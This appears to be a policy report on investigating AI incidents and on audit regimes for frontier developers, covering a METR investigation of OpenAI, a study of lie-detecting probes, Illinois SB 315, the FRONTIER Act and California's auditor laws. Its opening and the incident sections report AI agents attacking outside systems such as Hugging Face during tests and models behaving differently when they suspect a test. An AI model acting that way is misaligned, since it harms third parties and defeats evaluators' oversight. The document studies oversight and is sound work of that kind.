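If a new model attacks less often than an old one, a regulator would need to know whether it is safer or just suspects a test more often. Suppose the old model attacks in 20% of runs and the new one in 5%. If the new model suspects a test in three quarters of its runs and never attacks in those, it must attack in 20% of the others. It would then be as likely to attack as the old model whenever it did not suspect a test.

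Anthropic has agreed to a longer outside investigation of four other incidents, in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet. METR has eight weeks and wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI.

### What reached the authorities

In the British case, AISI, a public body, had the evidence from the start because it ran the test. But AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, according to CTech, and it has no law to enforce. If Mythos 5 had done the same thing in a private test, the government might have learned of it only if Anthropic chose to disclose it.

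OpenAI's account of its initial response to the break-in mentions Hugging Face, another affected software company, security consultants and lawyers, but no public authority. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in did not count as one. The law's definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This exclusion is strange, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not OpenAI was running a test. The European Commission could demand answers from OpenAI without relying on a reporting duty.

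California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's own report is likely to be more useful for that argument than METR's, because it records the warnings of May, June and early July.

The state can also use a lawsuit to get evidence that neither report contains, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI may be able to withhold some of this evidence, since it hired security experts, including the firm CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers, and the law often protects work done for lawyers. The evidence also arrives late and concerns an attack that has already happened.

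### Querying, looking inside and reading the files

The investigators in these cases had different kinds of access, and each kind lets an investigator answer different questions. Someone who can query a model can put it in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and count how often it attacks. This is called "black-box" access because she sees only what goes in and what comes out. A developer may also let her see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. She can then learn, for example, that a model which refused to attack came close to agreeing.

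With "white-box" access, an investigator can examine the model's internal computations. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The investigator can record these lists, called activations, and train a small program called a probe to find patterns in them. She needs training examples in which she already knows the truth. For instance, she might train a probe on activations from 500 lies and 500 honest answers, then use it to classify new answers. A probe might also detect that a model's activations represent its situation as a possible test when its written reasoning does not mention one, which would help to settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic.

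Transcripts show what a model did in an incident, while emails, alerts and interviews show what people knew and decided. Investigators could not have learned by querying the model that OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test on 27 June. However, METR's investigators had excellent records but could not query the main model, so they could not test whether it would have joined the attack if its own task had been solvable.

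### Can more data make up for less access?

Because developers resist giving outsiders deep access, Goyal and colleagues tested how well more data or computing power could substitute for it. They trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit, varying how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries or answers it could use, and its size. They ran each combination 64 times.

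The simplest audit estimated how differently a program treated two groups, much like a bias audit of hiring software. The researchers built 1,650 small programs and measured the average error of the probes' estimates, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. Looking inside the programs reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate such a gap, like an impact ratio, from the programs' outputs alone.

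Another audit looked for cheating by the developer. The auditor asked about one case, and a dishonest developer sent back the program's answer to a different case. This is hard to notice for an auditor who sees only a yes or no. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

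With only the yes-or-no answers, the probes scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the program's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more, to roughly 0.69, which is still a weak test for fraud. Additional queries stopped helping much after about 100 per program.

In the third audit, the closest to the July incidents, researchers tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used existing conversations in which the models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and hid those instructions from the probes.

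| What the probe had | Score for detecting lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

On average, 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the lack of a single layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The results also varied between models. Probes using only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so an access rule based on one model might be wrong for another.

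The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than chance. More data or deeper access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. This is a serious problem for incident investigators, who are usually looking for behaviour that nobody has labelled before.

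Many of the published scores are also the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test itself, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse. Other methods might outperform these probes with the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not measure the value of company records or interviews, and they note that other audits could give different results.

Their findings can still help a regulator negotiate with companies. If a company refuses to let a bias auditor look inside its program, the regulator can ask for the auditor to be allowed more queries instead, and lose little. It should be more reluctant to accept this substitute when the auditor is looking for lies or manipulated answers. A law that requires audits of AI developers, such as Illinois's, could specify what data and computing power auditors receive, as well as what access.

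### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company provides | Mainly an assessment of a particular system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More non-public information and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
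| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | An assessment of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception by the company | Enough evidence to rule out such a deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and trial audits that would make these levels practical and affordable. One problem they hope to solve is how an auditor can use information too sensitive for the company to hand over. For example, an AI system might analyse the information and give the auditor only the result.

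The METR investigation shows how hard AAL-4 would be to achieve. The investigators could check OpenAI's transcripts against a copy of the message board, but that copy also came from OpenAI. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything, but to rule that out they would have needed records that the company could not alter. They would also have needed a reliable way to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts without using OpenAI's own model.

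The investigation probably belongs at AAL-1, although it exceeded that level in some respects. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning, interviewed staff and tested whether the data were complete, so they took less on trust than most outside assessors of AI models do. But AAL-2 also calls for a broader assessment of the company, and the investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or decisions. They also depended on OpenAI to select and extract the data. They were not allowed to query the main model, which limited what they could learn, and OpenAI had the right to make cuts to what they published.

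The scale is meant for audits of a company's safety and security, so it is an imperfect fit for investigating a single incident. METR's findings about what the agents did that week deserve more confidence than readers might infer from the label AAL-1, but they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI could prevent another attack. To reach AAL-2, the investigators would have needed at least to examine OpenAI's safeguards and ask why its staff let the tests continue after the alert in June.

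## Yearly audits of frontier developers: Illinois, Congress and the White House

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI agreed. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require such audits, a form of third-party assurance. A bill in Congress would create stricter audits and override the Illinois law. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

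### Which companies Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any the developer adds later, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that trains such a model needs a yearly audit if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

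Only a handful of models had passed the training threshold by July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also reads the law as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based. However, the revenue test exempts a start-up that has spent billions on training but has little revenue.

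The final Act is less clear about modified models than an earlier draft. A sentence in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have exempted a developer from responsibility for versions of its model modified by an unrelated company. Lawmakers dropped that sentence but did not change the audit rules.

### One audit in 2028

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has revenue of $2 billion in 2027. From 1 January 2028 it must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful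 human oversight, or evading control.

Larkfield must also publish a report on each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. All these duties are in Section 10 of the Act, and the auditor checks whether Larkfield has complied with that section. The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, because they are in other sections.

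Larkfield chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not register auditors. A company can keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace one who writes a harsh report, so auditors have the same conflict of interest that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

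The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer presumably counts, but a consulting contract or free use of the developer's models might not. OpenAI, for example, gave METR's investigators $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

Even without a stricter definition, Larkfield may have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough.

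The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything Larkfield has published under the Act. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the models, so Larkfield could argue that it need not allow either. Larkfield can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these limits are sensible, since a leaked test of a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone build a weapon. But if the auditor can't keep notes or copies, it will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusions, and a second auditor will struggle to check them.

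The auditor's report must cover:

- whether Larkfield has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how Larkfield could comply better
- Larkfield's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, its staff and their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor must sign the report. The Act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but, as Brundage and colleagues found, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI. The first auditors will probably have to adapt methods from accounting and cybersecurity.

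Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If Larkfield hires an auditor in June 2028 and the work takes eight months, the public won't see either document until 2029. An audit in January 2028 would produce results sooner but be nearly useless, because Larkfield's duty to follow its framework only starts that month.

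Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Larkfield can be penalized for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report or breaking its own framework. A first penalty would cost it at most 0.05% of its yearly revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company of that size could be fined 3% of its yearly revenue, or $60 million.

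### What the state receives

Law firms describe this part of the Act differently. Crowell & Moring writes that the developer must give the state a copy of the audit report on request, and doesn't mention redactions. Latham & Watkins writes that the developer must send a redacted copy, as do Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The text of the Act supports the second description. The developer must send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days, without waiting for a request. A separate clause lets both offices see the report on request, but again only "with redactions".

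The Act gives the state no power to demand the unredacted report. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed. But the state can judge whether a redaction was necessary only from the developer's description.

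Suppose the auditor finds twelve deviations from Larkfield's framework, three of which involve weak protection against theft of the model. Larkfield could remove the details of those three on cybersecurity grounds. The state would then know less about them than about the other nine, even though they may matter most.

One clause exempts any unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected the state to hold some. A developer might volunteer one, or the Attorney General might obtain one by suing. The developer has to keep the unredacted version for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. But the Attorney General would first need grounds for a lawsuit, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages.

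European regulators get more information, since the Commission receives the full audits of online platforms and mostly unredacted model reports from AI developers that signed the Code of Practice.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether keeping those promises would reduce the risks enough. The Illinois Act requires only a compliance audit, although Crowell & Moring describe the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which sounds like an adequacy assessment.

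The difference matters because companies write their own frameworks. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Suppose Larkfield tests its models on a 20-step exercise that measures whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework requires extra safeguards only if a model gets all 20 steps right. Its new model gets 19 right, so Larkfield releases it without the safeguards. Larkfield passes the audit because the auditor confirms that it ran the test, recorded the score and had the right executive approve the release.

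This threshold is far too high. Even a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all 20 steps in only 36% of attempts (0.95<sup>20</sup>), so a single test would usually miss such a model.

Now suppose a more careful competitor requires safeguards once a model gets 10 steps right. Its model gets 12 right, so it adds the safeguards, but it runs only three of the four checks on them that its framework promises. Its auditor reports a material deviation, and the Attorney General can sue. Someone who compared the two audit reports would worry more about the competitor, even though it is the more careful company.

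The penalty for breaking a framework therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it can act on the change immediately. Larkfield could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March.

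Publication limits this somewhat, because outside researchers can read the framework and object to the threshold of 20 out of 20, unless Larkfield has redacted it. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield would be taking a legal risk if it knew its test was worthless and still called the model safe. But an auditor who thinks the threshold is absurd does not have to say so, because the Act requires recommendations only about compliance.

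There is still a good case for compliance audits. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company has kept a written promise, though they could easily disagree about how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Companies also have strong reasons to skip their own safety tests when a release is late, and an auditor with enough access could catch them.

### California, New York and equivalent federal rules

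California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large frontier developers to publish a framework. According to Latham & Watkins, neither state requires an audit. Developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could write that it consults outside experts where appropriate, and no auditor would have to check that it does.

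Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules if the state's emergency management agency decides that the two are equivalent. The federal rules must require incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The federal audits must also cover incident reporting, even though Illinois's own audits do not.

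A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates the Illinois Act, so the state would keep its power to seek penalties. But it might not receive incident reports, because the federal rules would not have to require developers to send them to Illinois.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The leading candidate for such a federal law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress as of 9 September.

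The bill would create two checks. The first is a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, with some nearly identical wording. The second is an adequacy assessment for the very largest developers, done by an "independent verification organization" (IVO) that the Department of Commerce has licensed.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
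| Main question | Did the company comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Checker | A competent firm without a financial interest | A competent firm without a financial interest | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the authority gets | A redacted report | An unredacted report for the Commerce official in charge, redacted copies for others | The full report, at the same time as the company |
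| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The spending test would cover the start-up that Illinois exempts, provided it has some revenue. The bill would also give auditors an explicit right to see systems and records and to question staff. Developers with weak frameworks would find its compliance audits harder to pass, because the Department of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

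The federal bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly. In Illinois, a developer that loses control of a model has to report this as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so it might have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

### How an adequacy assessment would work

An IVO would examine a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the company uses only internally. The IVO's report would have to describe any limits on its access. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The findings and that judgement would go to the Department of Commerce.

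If the IVO learned that a favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even if the company used it only internally.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as adequate. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. It is hard to see what test could distinguish between those two probabilities.

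Each IVO would propose its own methods and benchmarks when it applied for a licence. This would let methods improve without a new law. But the developer could choose the IVO whose methods suited it best.

The bill gives some protection against lenient IVOs. The Department of Commerce could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which amounts to a back-check. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. IVOs would therefore have a good reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable weakness in case one caused trouble later.

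However, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, most organisations might turn down the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But victims could not win by proving only negligence. Under such a rule, PIP's patients could not have sued TÜV Rheinland for its negligent checks on breast implants.

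### Who should regulate frontier developers

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

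This could leave a gap between state and federal audits, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start but developers would have a year to hire their first federal auditors. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, the ban would end Illinois's audits just before they began, and companies could wait until December 2028 to hire federal auditors. The adequacy assessments could start even later, since developers would have a year from when the first IVO with room for a client is licensed.

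Supporters of the bill want to avoid having different laws in different states. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that the bill would protect the public and give developers clear rules. His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin adds that it would spare smaller companies. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and has IVOs assess whether a framework is adequate.

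The argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws is not very strong so far. Apart from the Illinois audit, Latham & Watkins considers the three state laws similar enough for a company to comply with all of them after modest adjustments. The better argument for the bill is that it would require adequacy assessments, which no state law does.

The override of state laws is also a political obstacle. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called it a "non-starter" when Obernolte and Trahan put it in a broader draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The override would also make the whole country depend on a single federal office. If that office licensed weak IVOs, no state could require a better audit.

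The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for SB 315 and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe happens. The Trump administration, by contrast, strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues.

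OpenAI endorsed SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring. The company may sincerely want outside audits, but endorsing this law also required little sacrifice, since the audits do not start until 2028 and will judge the company largely by a framework it writes itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors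 to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying |

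The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them and well before Congress is likely to. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The magazine also reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

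Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline currently faces no penalty. The deadline also applies only to hiring the auditor. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

The list of commitments does not specify what the auditors should examine, so one company could ask for a review of its written procedures while another could let its auditor test unreleased models. The list also does not specify whether the auditor should judge compliance or adequacy, how independent the auditor must be, or whether the government or the public will see the report.

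The order of the deadlines creates another problem. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their safety controls. An auditor who starts work in early January may have no agreed criteria to audit against, in which case each company will write its own.

The audits could still be useful practice. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before Illinois requires a real one. For this trial, a company could ask its new auditor for the same report that Illinois will require in 2028 and learn whether the auditor has enough access to write it.

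## Who may audit AI: California's register and the UK's plans

From 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire a competent auditor, but the developers will largely decide who is competent. A government can control the quality of auditors without doing audits itself, by deciding who may do the work, inspecting how they do it and banning those who do it badly. California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The UK is trying to create a profession of AI assessors that people join voluntarily.

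California's two laws regulate auditors but do not require any company to have an audit. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements", but a clause in one of the laws rules out such requirements.

### What California counts as an audit

The first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. For example, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would be covered. An outside researcher who tests whether a model can help make a weapon probably would not need to register. Neither would an auditor who works only on the Illinois audits, assuming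 that "state law" means California's.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. Lawmakers probably did not mean this ban to include first-party checks, because the register is only for auditors who assess AI on someone else's behalf. But the ban covers any "person", which, read literally, could include a company's own compliance staff. The agency can settle the question by regulation.

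### Getting on the register

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets.

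The law requires no exam, minimum experience or accreditation, so a firm founded last month could register. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers can use the register to find out who an auditor is and what it claims to do, but they have to judge its quality themselves.

The law is stricter about the audits themselves. The audit team must have the necessary skills between them and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years. The report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. These disclosures would help readers distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one.

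The law gives auditors no right of access. If a company refuses to show its test results, the auditor can only record the refusal or decline the job. The report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state.

The auditor may not check its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the company doesn't count as such an interest. Someone who helped to run the audited part of the company within the past 12 months may not work on the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company the day after signing a favourable report.

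Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the requirements on independence and report content, but they must still register.

### Complaints and removal

Anyone can use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may then investigate and demand the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first explain its reasons and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It refers violations by accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

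The law sets no fines of its own and does not provide for routine inspections. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that a regulator that waits for complaints will receive few. A company that has just received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, who would know if a colleague had skipped the tests. The law's most useful provision may therefore be one that, according to CalMatters, forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting violations or to punish those who do.

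### Independent verification organisations

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state will call them "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, the term the federal FRONTIER Act uses for its licensed assessors. The federal bill would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, but doing so is optional in California.

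An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for choosing applicants, and must at least consider their technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge a company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, covering matters such as false statements in an application, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

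Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The law does not require the IVO to tell the state what it found at any particular company.

| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* |
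| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the criteria and procedures for IVOs |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for opening the register and the complaints page; ban on unregistered auditors begins |

SB 813 sets no deadline for choosing the first IVO. Under the rules in the last row of the table, auditors would have no time to register before the ban began if the agency opened the register on the last permitted day.

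### Should the audits or the auditors come first?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposed SB 813. Its members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, so it represents both companies that might be audited and companies that might audit them. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, BSA (2026) argued that California was choosing auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. It also complained that an IVO would not need a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might trust the state's choice anyway. BSA wanted California to rely on international standards, and on companies' own risk management and impact assessments, which are first-party assurance.

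Supporters replied that a state cannot sensibly require audits until somebody decides who is qualified to do them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers, lists several California bills that would have required independent audits of AI, including an early version of SB 53. None of those audit requirements had become law by July 2026. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to requiring audits.

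The supporters have the better argument about which should come first, qualifying auditors or requiring audits. If each has to wait for the other, a state will never do either. But BSA is right that the criteria are thin, and the final law contains less than the version many supporters endorsed. The Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, praised a proposed commission that would write and update safety standards. Lawmakers removed the commission on 24 August, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

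BSA also feared that lawsuits would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if it followed a standard "identified" under the law. A company might then buy an audit in case it gets sued. Early drafts went much further and would have given developers of certified models a legal defence, which later became a presumption that they had taken reasonable care.

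Some legal benefit is probably necessary, since few companies would pay for a demanding assessment that did nothing for them. BSA makes a stronger case on the narrower point that the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how, so a company cannot be sure which audits will count. Removing the commission, a change BSA welcomed, caused part of this vagueness.

Other states may avoid some of these problems by waiting. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license AI auditors, and lawmakers there will probably consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

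### Britain's three options

Britain faced a similar problem without having passed a law on AI audits. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the government found that buyers could not tell how good AI assurance companies were. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that it considered three ways to improve this:

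| Option | What somebody checks | What can still go wrong with an audit of a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | The assessor's knowledge and conduct | A skilled assessor uses a poor test for bias |
| Certification of methods | The test or procedure | A careless assessor runs a good test on the wrong data |
| Accreditation of firms | The firm's competence, impartiality and procedures | The firm's few experts leave soon after it passes |

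The UK government chose to begin with professional qualifications for the people who assess AI systems. This makes sense while methods are changing quickly, because a good assessor can learn a new method. An official who certified a test for bias or deception today might have to withdraw the certificate next year, and an accreditor needs a settled standard to hold firms to. But without agreed methods, two qualified assessors may still use different tests and reach different results.

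Firms that certify companies' AI management systems can already get accredited. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, reported that 12 organisations were applying in addition to the first group, which included Schellman and TÜV UK.

The consortium to build the new profession, led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, started work in June 2026, nine months after the government announced the consortium. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information they need from the companies they assess. BCS also plans a registration process, described in its *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. In September, techUK's *One year on* reported that the code, skills framework and map were still in progress.

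The map may be the most urgent of these, because assessors already complain that companies show them too little. Anthropic proposed more specific terms in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish its own view of the risks and say whether the developer had removed too much from the public report. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be free to criticise the developer. A voluntary British code could recommend such terms to assessors, but developers would not have to accept them.

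### How many auditors are there?

The size of the field depends on what counts as an AI auditor. According to BCS, Britain's AI assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and government analysts think it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year. But the groups that called the field "virtually non-existent" were partly right, because much of the market consists of advice, software and checks on ordinary business systems, and only a few hundred people specialise in assessing the most capable models.

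A large firm that audits a bank's complaints software cannot simply use the same team to audit a frontier developer. The team might need people who understand how a model is trained, how someone could steal it and what a biologist could do with its answers. Such people are also hard to recruit because the developers pay high salaries.

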